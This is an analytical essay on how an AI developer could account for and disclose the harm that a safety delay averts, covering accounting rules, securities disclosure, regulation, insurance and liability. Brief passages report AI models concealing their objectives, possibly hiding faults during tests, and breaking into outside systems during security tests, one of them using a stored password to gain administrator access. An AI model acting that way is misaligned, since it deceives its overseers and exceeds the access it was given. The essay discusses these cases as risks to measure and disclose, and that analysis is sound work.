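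A company can also make its models safer without delaying them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from the development of stronger models. If it comes from customers, they get less service now but receive better models on time. If it comes from development, customers wait longer for those models and for the computing power freed when development ends. In the main scenario, giving up 11.5% of customers' services during an 18-month period of rapid progress lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. These results depend on assumed risks, but they show that the benefits of a delay should be compared with those of reduced service as well as with doing nothing.

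### Rivals and postponed disasters

A delay averts less harm if a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway. Jones told Gilson that each AI company can reason that "whatever happens is going to happen" even if it slows down. If there is an 80% chance that a rival would do the same damage, the $10 billion in averted harm falls to $2 billion, which is less than the time cost. The delay could even increase the danger by giving the lead to a less careful company.

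But if rivals take business during the delay, the company's loss also overstates the cost to society. If rivals erode the new model's advantage at 50% a year, shareholders lose $24 billion instead of $4.1 billion. Much of the extra $20 billion goes to the rivals' shareholders, or to customers through lower prices. Strong competition therefore makes the share price overstate the delay's cost to society, and it also makes the delay less likely to prevent harm.

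A delay might also persuade rivals to wait. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call in September, though agreeing is easier than postponing a model. If the main rivals delayed too, they would be less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Another objection is that a delay may only postpone the danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of creating a stronger one. Slowing development doesn't by itself reduce the second risk, and it adds months of the first, so it matters a great deal how the company uses the time.

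In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months, and it normally uses half for developing stronger models and 5% for safety research. After a six-week delay, its computing power would have grown enough that it could develop at the original pace with about 43% of the total. It could use the seven percentage points this frees to more than double its safety research, or to catch up and cancel the delay.

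Postponing a disaster still has some value, because people get to live normally for longer. A 1% chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $1 trillion. Postponing that loss by six weeks is worth $2.3 billion at a discount rate of 2%, or $11.5 billion at the 10% used for shareholders. This gap is large enough that someone could defend or dismiss the same delay by changing the rate.

### Investors who own the rest of the economy

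A saver with $100,000 in an index fund owns about $420 of Anthropic, including what she holds through Amazon. A six-week delay costs her $1.20 if rivals gain nothing. If a catastrophe would halve the value of her fund, reducing the chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth $5 to her, so she gains from the delay. Someone who owns only Anthropic would lose from it. She breaks even if the delay reduces the chance by about 1 in 42,000, while the Anthropic-only shareholder needs a reduction of 1 in 350.

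If rivals erode the new model's advantage at 50% a year, her Anthropic holding loses $7, more than the $5. But she may own some of those rivals. If Alphabet and Meta win the customers, she recovers part of the $7 through their shares. Any business that goes to a company outside the fund is still a loss to her.

She clearly has more to lose when every AI developer and supplier slows down together. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 14 September, which would have cost her $500 in a fund that tracked it. To make up for that, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of her fund halving by one percentage point. Part of the fall had other causes, though, and the index soon recovered.

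A shareholder might also gain from a delay for reasons unrelated to safety. In early 2026, software shares were a third below their peak because investors feared competition from AI, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. A delay that protects these companies from better products helps their shareholders at their customers' expense.

Even diversified investors count only damage to their investments, which leaves out deaths and the losses of people who own no shares. They also can't outvote Anthropic's founders, who have a far larger share of their wealth in the company than an index investor does.

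## What accounting and securities rules let a company report

Suppose Anthropic spends $50 million during a six-week delay on better misuse classifiers, which then prevent $10 billion of damage to hospitals. Its accounts will show the $50 million expense but not the $10 billion benefit, even if everyone agrees that the classifiers prevented the damage.

The time cost of the delay won't be listed separately either, because companies don't record income they might have earned sooner. But investors can see a shortfall by comparing revenue with analysts' forecasts. In the earlier example of a release pause, revenue would be about $770 million below a forecast that had counted on the new model. Nobody forecasts how many hospital break-ins Anthropic's models will lead to, so investors can't see a reduction in the same way.

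### Safety research as an expense

The US accounting standard for research and development, Topic 730, requires companies to expense most of these costs as they incur them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board adopted this rule in 1974 because it reasoned that companies can't tell in advance which projects will pay off, and it had found little connection between what they spent on research and what they later earned. Under this rule, a safety researcher's pay reduces profit in the quarter she does the work. But if a company can use its computer chips for something else after the research, it can spread their cost over several years.

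The international standard, IAS 38, is a little less strict. Research is still an expense, but a company records development costs as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the product is feasible and will probably bring in income. US software rules allow something similar in some cases. A developer might meet these conditions for a classifier that it needs before it can sell a finished model. The asset would start at no more than $50 million, because IAS 38 starts from what the company spent. It would qualify because of the expected sales, and the calculation would not include the damage to hospitals.

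It is also hard to tell how much of a company's research spending goes to safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". A researcher who stops a model from deceiving people makes it more useful to customers and less dangerous to everyone else, and any split of her salary between these two benefits would be arbitrary. Anthropic's total expenses need not have changed when it moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work in November.

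### Losses that happen and losses that don't

A contingency is a possible gain or loss that depends on an uncertain future event, such as a court's verdict. The US standard is Topic 450 and the international one is IAS 37.

| Situation | Topic 450 | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| When a company records a loss | The loss is likely and the company can estimate it | A past event created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and a reliable estimate is possible |
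| What it records if every amount in a range is equally likely | The lowest amount | The midpoint |
| When it only describes a possible loss in the notes | The chance is more than remote | The chance is more than remote |
| When it records a gain | Generally once it has realised the gain | Once the gain is virtually certain |

Suppose criminals use a model to steal a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer's lawyers expect to lose, and think the damages could be anything from $100 million to $500 million. Under US rules the developer records a loss of $100 million and discloses that it could lose up to $400 million more. Under international rules it records $300 million.

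If the hospital then settles for $60 million, the US company reverses the other $40 million and reports it as a gain. It could not have reported a gain from delaying the model and preventing the break-in.

The prevented break-in doesn't meet the definition of any item in a company's accounts. An asset has to be a right or resource that the company controls, and Anthropic has no claim on the hospital records that stayed safe. Anthropic has earned no income, because nobody has paid it, and it has no liability to cancel, because the break-in never happened. The rules on contingent gains cover only money the company may receive, for example if it sues someone for stealing its model weights.

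The accounts also leave out most of the benefit to shareholders. A delay that cut the chance of losing the whole company by 0.29 percentage points would be worth $4.1 billion to them. But Anthropic would never have recorded the expected loss, because a disaster with a 2% chance is too unlikely to qualify. Even insurers can't set aside reserves for next year's hurricanes under these rules.

### Why the rules are so cautious

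Under both US and international accounting standards, a reported figure should ideally be verifiable, meaning that informed people working independently would reach roughly the same figure. Informed people could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the harm a delay averts, with one estimating $1 billion and another $100 billion. An auditor has no record of past AI catastrophes that would rule out either estimate.

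If companies could count averted harm as income, managers would be tempted to choose higher estimates of it. Excluding share-based pay and donations, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Counting even $10 billion of averted harm as income would have raised that profit to $11.6 billion. A company with very dangerous models could report more of this income than a careful one, because it would have more harm to avert.

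The energy company Enron, for example, valued long-term contracts at its managers' own estimates of their worth. In 2000 and 2001 it reported about $110 million of profit from a plan to deliver films over the internet with the video rental chain Blockbuster, though the project never got beyond a small trial.

Verifiability can't be the whole explanation, though. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion in March 2026, using estimates that nobody could check against a market price. But Amazon owned the notes and could expect to receive money or shares for them. A company that prevents harm to strangers gets nothing it could sell by doing so, and it couldn't put the averted harm in its accounts even if it had a perfect estimate.

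### What a company must tell investors

Companies can describe in words what they can't include in their accounts. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the US rulebook for such disclosures, requires a "risk factors" section describing the main things that make the shares a risky investment. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, in which managers explain the company's results. They must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or profit. Broadly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

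The $770 million shortfall in the release pause example is 4.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company would find it hard to leave that out of its first annual report as a listed company, due by the end of March 2027. Managers have more discretion in reporting a training delay, which doesn't reduce current income and may reduce later income only a little if rivals don't catch up.

A small chance of catastrophe can also be material. A 1% chance that Anthropic's shares become worthless is an expected loss of $14.2 billion, which most shareholders would want to know about. But this calculation leaves out any harm beyond the shareholders' own losses.

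Under a 1995 US law, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit against a listed company over a forecast that turned out wrong, if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. The law excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, although courts sometimes give similar protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings. The law could cover a later forecast that training will start in January.

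The securities-law safe harbor for forward-looking statements doesn't cover claims about the past, such as a statement that a delay prevented a theft. If that statement was misleading, investors who bought shares because of it might sue. They would have little basis for suing a company that had said nothing about the thefts it prevented, so a cautious lawyer would probably delete the claim.

### The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus

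According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October devotes 69,800 words to risk, about 30% of the filing. The length alone is weak evidence of whether the company is honest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) cites Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before going public.

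Anthropic described catastrophic risk more directly than the website The State of AI had expected. The site had predicted that the company would describe this risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, since there was "no settled language" for telling investors that a product might contribute to human extinction. Anthropic acknowledged that people inside and outside the company worried about existential risks from AI without proper safeguards, and warned that its most capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company also conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already circumvented some of them.

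Anthropic also disclosed problems with its safety research. Nolan reported that Claude does a growing share of this work, so a misaligned model could undermine it. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This would make it harder to tell what a delay had achieved, because a model that does better on safety tests after six weeks of extra work may be safer or may have learned to hide its faults.

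Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic plays down existential risk, mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording "concerns have been raised" does leave out how worried the company itself is. The filing's wording is also very mild compared with Amodei's estimate, noted by Nolan, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

The filing also barely covers some less dramatic harms. Chakravorti found only one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing about workers losing skills because AI does their work. If doctors get worse at diagnosis because they rely on AI, that is a problem for their patients, but Anthropic may never have to pay for the harm.

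Anthropic also described its safety measures as a business risk because they may delay revenue and weaken its competitive position. Radar Digital noted that Anthropic didn't disclose whether the training delay mentioned in the filing had changed its launch schedule, so investors lacked the most important input for estimating the cost of the delay. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warned that its directors' duty to weigh the interests of people other than shareholders could affect the value of the shares.

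OpenAI has not published a prospectus for comparison. When it does, the same rules on risk factors will apply. It could choose to write more than Anthropic about harm to other people, but those rules would not require it to.

### Harm as a cost, delay as a risk

The rules on risk factors ask what could go wrong for investors, and this determines how a company describes both harm and delay.

| Event | How it fits into a risk section |
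|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to break into a hospital | Lawsuits, new regulation and damage to the company's reputation |
| The company delays a model | Slower progress, later revenue and lost customers |
| The delay prevents the break-in | No required place |

A company might want to add to the first row that it has delayed a model to make such break-ins less likely. But the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission often ask companies to remove reassuring language from risk factors, which is sensible because it can obscure the warning to investors. The company can still describe its precautions elsewhere in the filing, though it would have to word them carefully for the legal reasons already mentioned.

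Companies can be much more precise about incidents that happened than about ones they may have prevented. Four of Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems during security tests because a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Radar Digital reported that these sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and that one model used a stored password to gain administrator access. Anthropic then suspended some of the tests. This may have prevented more intrusions, but tests that weren't run produced no logs to show whether it did.

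Anthropic also warned in the filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reported. If someone used one of its models to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could cite Anthropic's admission that its safeguards were incomplete as evidence that it knew of the danger.

A detailed account of a delay could create the same problem. Suppose Anthropic announced that six weeks of extra work had halved the risk of misuse. Someone harmed by an earlier model could ask why the company had not spent six weeks on that one. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. This rule doesn't protect a company that made and announced the improvement before the accident.

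### The public benefit statement

Delaware requires something broader from a public benefit corporation. At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The statement has to include:

- the board's objectives
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- facts based on those standards
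- an assessment of how well the company has done.

Anthropic could explain in this statement what a delay had achieved, but it doesn't have to, because the board chooses the objectives and the standards. The board could, for example, measure safety by the number of people working on it or the number of serious incidents. Delaware doesn't require an outside audit, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

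Anthropic has promised to publish a report every year, which is more than the law requires. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress towards five goals and includes a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The first goal is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, so that people can develop and use powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The benefits of a delay would belong under this goal.

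Anthropic's disclosures include several results, so Chakravorti's criticism that they describe "effort rather than results" is not entirely fair. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office used to need up to a day to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak, and with Claude it needs less than an hour. She also reports that security workers have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

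These are benefits of using Claude, however, and taken alone they are arguments against delay. The software flaws come closest to averted harm, since attackers could have exploited them. But we can't tell from the figure how many attacks there would have been. Attackers might never have found most of the flaws, or a single flaw might have let criminals into thousands of companies.

The criticism is more convincing about who decides what counts as success. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Kreps, the Cornell professor, worried that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask the right questions.

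Other listed public benefit corporations offer little guidance because they are much smaller and their benefits are often easier to count. The eyewear company Warby Parker, for example, can report how many pairs of glasses it has given away. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to others.

### What California and the EU require

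Two newer sets of rules directly address risks to the public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties.

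| | California's SB 53 | EU law and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Presumed to pose systemic risk if trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Safety plan | Published and reviewed every year | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
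| Report on each model | Published by the time of release, with a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment | Sent to the AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Developers have to explain in their safety plans how they will decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so readers can learn in advance what might cause a delay. Neither set of rules requires developers to report afterwards what a delay achieved.

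In both places, the report on a model is due when the developer releases the model. If Anthropic holds back a finished model, it can also hold back the public report on that model's risks. If it delays training, there is no model to assess yet. California requires large developers to submit summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

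The EU code requires a developer's report on a model to justify going ahead by explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could change that judgement. The report has no equivalent section for a developer that decides to wait, so officials may receive no explanation for a delay. This makes sense for a regulator whose main concern is to stop dangerous releases, and a developer that had to justify every delay might delay less often.

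Some evidence about a delay could still end up in these reports. A developer that spends six weeks improving its classifiers will probably describe them and its test results when it releases the model. A reader would learn how well the classifiers work now, but would need the results from before the delay to see what the six weeks contributed. Estimating the harm averted would also require knowing how criminals would have used the model with the weaker classifiers.

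SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI that break its rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers therefore have a legal reason to avoid exaggerating the benefits of a delay, but they have no legal duty to estimate them.

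When Amodei announced the delay in November, he said its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", the Associated Press reported. He did not have to say how much safer the next model would be as a result. California must publish its first annual summary of reported safety incidents in 2027. If there are very few incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether delays, other safeguards or luck kept the number low.

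## Ways to report harm that a delay may have prevented

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't observe the accidents that its rules prevent, but it has put a dollar value on averted radiation exposure since the 1970s. Flood agencies and companies that sell low-carbon products also publish figures for damage that didn't happen. All of them compare what happened with a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Most disputes about their figures are about that baseline.

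### Averted radiation

The commission measures radiation doses to the public in person-rem, where a rem is a unit of dose. If 1,000 people receive one rem each, their combined dose is 1,000 person-rem. Since 2022 the commission has valued an averted person-rem at $5,200 in its guidance. This figure is roughly the $9 million it assigns to preventing a death, multiplied by a 0.058% chance of dying for each rem a person receives.

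Suppose a backup pump would cut the annual chance of a severe accident at a reactor from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. The accident would expose people within 50 miles to 2 million person-rem, so the pump averts an average of 20 person-rem a year, worth $104,000. Over the reactor's remaining 20 years that comes to $2.1 million, or $1.6 million discounted at 3% and $1.1 million at 7%. Analysts then add averted property damage and compare the total with the price of the pump.

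The baseline is the same reactor without the pump. Engineers estimate its accident rate by listing the chains of failures that could melt the core and working out how likely each chain is. They know the failure rates of many individual parts well, because pumps and valves fail fairly often, but they know much less about whole reactors. At least five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or roughly one every 4,000 reactor-years. This average is a reason to be cautious about a figure of 1 in 50,000 for a particular plant, but it doesn't disprove that figure, because the five reactors had different designs and safety rules.

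A plant's owner can also bias the result by choosing favourable inputs. New York State objected to the clean-up costs and times in the analysis for Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, and in 2016 the commission told its staff to repeat the calculation with other values. In 2012 the commission's staff recommended filtered vents for reactors similar to those at Fukushima, even though the calculated benefits were lower than the cost, because they thought the calculation left out too much. The commissioners did not require the filters.

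### Floods that really happened

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency does its loss avoidance studies after a real flood, so it doesn't have to guess the chance of one. Its analysts measure how high the water rose, estimate the damage it would have done without flood protection, and subtract the actual damage.

Suppose a town spent $6 million raising 100 houses, each worth $200,000, and a flood later reached two feet above the old floor level. If houses flooded to that depth typically lose 25% of their value, the flood would have cost the owners $5 million without the project. It did $200,000 of damage, so the project avoided $4.8 million in losses, or 80% of what the town spent.

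This is the most trustworthy of the three methods because other people can measure the high-water marks and check the old floor heights. But an agency that studies only its successful projects will make flood protection look better than it is. A levee may also push water onto a neighbouring town whose losses nobody subtracts. And a levee can encourage people to build behind it. If half the houses exist only because of the levee, counting all of them doubles the losses it seems to have avoided.

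### Avoided emissions

A company that sells efficient light bulbs may claim credit for the emissions its customers avoid. Suppose it sells a million 9-watt LED bulbs, each used for 1,000 hours a year on electricity that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The company can claim 20,400 tonnes a year if its customers would otherwise have used 60-watt incandescent bulbs, but only 400 tonnes if they would have bought a rival's 10-watt LED bulbs.

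A company that sells efficient light bulbs knows how many it sold, but it usually has to guess what customers would have bought instead, and it has a reason to assume they would have bought older, less efficient ones. It can also publish figures for its best products and leave out the ones that increase emissions. Its chip supplier may claim the same avoided emissions. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for companies' emissions accounts, companies are supposed to report avoided emissions separately from their own, so that a manufacturer can't subtract its customers' savings from what its factories emit.

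Forest protection shows how far a self-chosen baseline can be from the truth. Companies buy credits from projects that promise to prevent deforestation, and the number of credits depends on how much forest the developers say would otherwise have disappeared. In *Action Needed to Make Carbon Offsets from Forest Conservation Work for Climate Change Mitigation* (2023), Thales West and colleagues compared project sites with similar unprotected land. By that comparison, only about 6% of the 89 million credits expected from eighteen projects corresponded to real reductions. Verra, which certifies many such projects, disputed the method.

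### What is missing for AI

Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of a rare accident from the failure rates of common parts. AI researchers have no agreed list of the steps that lead from a new model to a catastrophe, and no failure rate for most of the steps they suspect. A flood agency can wait for a flood, which isn't possible with a catastrophe that might kill everyone. West's team could compare protected forests with many unprotected ones, but only a few companies build frontier models, and each may change its plans when another announces a delay.

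People also disagree about the basic odds of harm. Amodei and Lifland both think AI could be catastrophic, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. He reads Amodei's essay as suggesting that a slowdown within the US could be enough. They could see the same test results and still disagree about whether a six-week delay had made a noticeable difference.

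Smaller harms are easier to count. People try to misuse models every day, so a developer could imitate a loss avoidance study by replaying real requests. Suppose the developer delays a model to improve its misuse classifiers. After the release, reviewers collect 1,000 requests they judge to be serious attack attempts. The new classifiers stopped 900 of them, and the old ones stop 600 when run on the same requests, so the delay prevented 300 dangerous answers.

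This doesn't mean the delay prevented 300 attacks, since many of the users would have failed or given up anyway. The reviewers also can't count requests that nobody noticed, and attackers would have written their requests differently against the old classifiers. The developer would probably have improved those classifiers after an early release, so it should stop counting at the point when they would have caught up. Even with these problems, the count is based on events that happened, while the earlier estimate of $10 billion in averted harm depends on an assumed probability.

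### Chakravorti's Public Risk Statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti's proposal for a separate Public Risk Statement would also start from real events. He and the charity Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks from court cases, investigations, news and technical reports. It records each risk's severity, who was harmed, and whether a remedy is ready. He suggests comparing the register with Anthropic's prospectus to find what the company left out. The statement would also have to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

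This would give the public a better account of harm than the risk section of a prospectus. But it has no counterfactual baseline, so it can't show what a delay prevented. Some entries also have little to do with frontier models, such as the fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged someone in the Netherlands. Anthropic could fairly object to listing that as harm caused by Claude, though it could use the same argument to exclude cases in which a customer misused Claude.

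The register may help more in the long run. If its editors recorded incidents consistently for ten years, researchers would begin to have a record like the one insurers have for house fires. They would need to account for improvements in reporting, which can raise the number of recorded incidents even as the danger falls.

### Risk estimates before and after

A company could also publish its estimate of a risk when it decides to delay and again when it resumes work. The difference would be its estimate of what the delay had achieved.

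Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and outside evaluators check parts of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside check can therefore support a company's general conclusion and still reveal a disagreement that matters for the next decision.

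A report's wording can hide how close a result is to a threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

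METR's estimates show how wide an honest range can be. Brinsa reported that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main calculation gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster. That figure measures something different and could easily be quoted by mistake.

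Researchers could estimate that rate from many test scores. They have no comparable scores for the chance of a catastrophe, so estimates of it before and after a delay will be much less certain. Comparing the two estimates would be more useful for a narrower event, such as someone stealing a model's weights within a year.

### Faults found during the delay

The company could report how many faults it found during the delay that it would have missed if it had kept to the original date, how serious they were, and how many it had fixed. A list of these faults is easier to check than a probability of harm.

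A company could inflate its count of faults found during a delay by including trivial ones, or by saving up known ones and "finding" them during the delay. A more honest company might look worse because it searched harder. A long list also doesn't show whether many more faults remain.

Two teams that search separately can estimate how many faults both have missed, using a method that software engineers borrowed from biologists, who use it to count fish. Suppose the first team finds 20 serious faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 are half the total, which is then about 30. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain.

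This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both teams tend to miss the hardest ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. Both teams may also miss a fault if the model hides it during tests.

### Insurance

An insurer that expects a delay to prevent accidents should charge less to cover the model. Unlike a company's own risk estimate, the premium comes from someone who loses money if they underestimate the risk.

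Suppose an insurer would charge $30 million a year to cover up to $1 billion of damage from misuse if the company released a model now, but $24 million if it first spent six weeks improving its classifiers. If the insurer charges one and a half times the claims it expects, it expects $20 million a year in claims without the delay and $16 million with it, so it estimates that the delay would prevent $4 million a year of insured damage. The company should ask for both quotes on the same day, because a hurricane or a change in interest rates between them could also change the price.

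The price doesn't reflect losses above the $1 billion limit. US nuclear operators face the same problem on a larger scale, since the law limits the cover for a single accident to roughly $16 billion. A developer could also get a cheaper quote by narrowing the cover, so readers would have to compare the terms as well as the price.

Many insurers may not want to offer much cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Insurers rely on most of their customers not making a claim in the same year, but one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once.

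### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn a high rate of interest on the money they lend, but they lose some or all of that money if a defined disaster happens. In January 2023, the insurer Beazley sold a $45 million catastrophe bond covering cyberattacks.

Suppose investors in an AI catastrophe bond demand 6 percentage points more than the safe interest rate, and they usually want this extra interest to be three times the loss they expect. This implies they expect to lose 2% a year. If a delay lowers the extra interest to 5.4 points, the implied expected loss falls to 1.8%. A liquid bond would provide a daily price for part of the averted harm, which could be reported alongside the daily share price.

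The bond's terms would have to define the disaster, though. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, had such complicated conditions that they did not pay out their roughly $196 million until spring 2020, after COVID-19 had spread around the world. An AI bond would need a rule for deciding whether a model had caused a blackout or only helped someone who could have caused it anyway. The seller could make the bond look safe by writing a rule that almost no event would satisfy. Investors would not pay to insure against extinction, for the reason given earlier.

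### Liability

Courts could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Their share prices would then reflect more of the harm that a delay averts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that after some smaller accidents, developers should also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe they had risked.

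Suppose a release carries the earlier example's 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, which amounts to an expected harm of $10 billion, and a 1% chance of a warning accident that everyone survives. A court would have to award $1 trillion after the warning accident to make the developer pay for that $10 billion on average. Shareholders of a company the size of Anthropic could just about lose that much. A smaller developer would go bankrupt before paying it all, and a large one might move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money.

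The court would also need to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, so liability doesn't remove the need to agree on probabilities. If Anthropic had to pay for all $10 billion of harm, a delay that averted it would raise the company's value by only 0.7%, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price. Stronger liability may still be worthwhile because it changes what managers do.

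| Proposal | Baseline | Unit | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Risk Statement | None | Harms that happened | Mostly, from public records | Blame customers |
| Estimates before and after | Going ahead on the original date | Probability | Partly, with access to the evidence | Exaggerate the first estimate |
| Faults found | Faults missed on the original date | Faults by severity | Yes, if they can repeat the tests | Count trivial faults |
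| Insurance quotes | Insurer's view of an early release | Dollars a year | Yes, if the company publishes the terms | Narrow the cover |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors' view before the news | Interest rate | Yes, but the price includes other news | Write a rule that rarely pays |
| Wider liability | Share price before the news | Dollars a share | Hardly, because the price is too noisy | Use a small subsidiary |

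Reports of faults and test results are the most practical first attempt because a company can produce them without a new law or market, and a second team can repeat the work.

### A one-page statement for the six-week delay

The table shows what Anthropic could publish in January, when it decides whether to start training. It combines facts the company has announced with invented results, which are marked in the last column.

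| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Start of pretraining moved from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest; announced on 30 November; exact date of the decision not published | Announced |
| Time cost | $4.1 billion if rivals gain nothing; $24 billion if they erode the new model's advantage at 50% a year | Calculated earlier from assumed inputs |
| Safeguards changed | More than 100 further employees moving to safety and security work; stronger protection of the weights | Announced |
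| Tests before and after | Hired attackers copied dummy weights in 6 of 20 attempts before the changes and 1 of 20 after | Invented |
| Faults found | 25 serious faults, 22 of them fixed; about 5 more probably undiscovered | Invented |
| Change in risk | Chance of theft within a year of training: down from 4% to 2% (company's security team); reduction of 0 to 3 percentage points (outside evaluators) | Invented |
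| Not known | Whether the next model will be better aligned; what a thief would do with the weights; whether a rival's model would allow the same harm | Open questions |

The company should publish the assumptions behind the time cost, so that a reader who thinks rivals move faster can recalculate it.

The test results look impressive, but with only 20 attempts, a gap this wide would appear about one time in eleven even if the new protection made no difference. The attackers may also have improved with practice, in which case the new protection is better than the result suggests. An outside evaluator should choose the attackers and set the rules before the work begins, because otherwise the company could hire a weaker team for the second round.

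A training delay causes a problem for the alignment entry. Anthropic can attack its own security before and after the six weeks, but it can't test a model it hasn't trained. It could try its new alignment methods on an existing model and report the results, while acknowledging that the next model may behave differently. A company that pauses the release of a finished model could test that model before and after the pause.

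It may also be hard to tell which changes resulted from the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work in the months before the announcement, and Nolan reported that it had also tightened its internal security. If those changes would have happened anyway, the baseline should include them. The statement should count only the extra protection that Anthropic would have lacked on the original start date.

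### Who could attest it

A financial auditor could confirm the dates, the staff transfers and the arithmetic behind the time cost. Checking the technical entries requires people who understand frontier models and have access to the company's internal information.

By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had let in independent evaluators. They had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR staff can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic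 can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit for a delay statement |
|---|---|---|
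| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run in its first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
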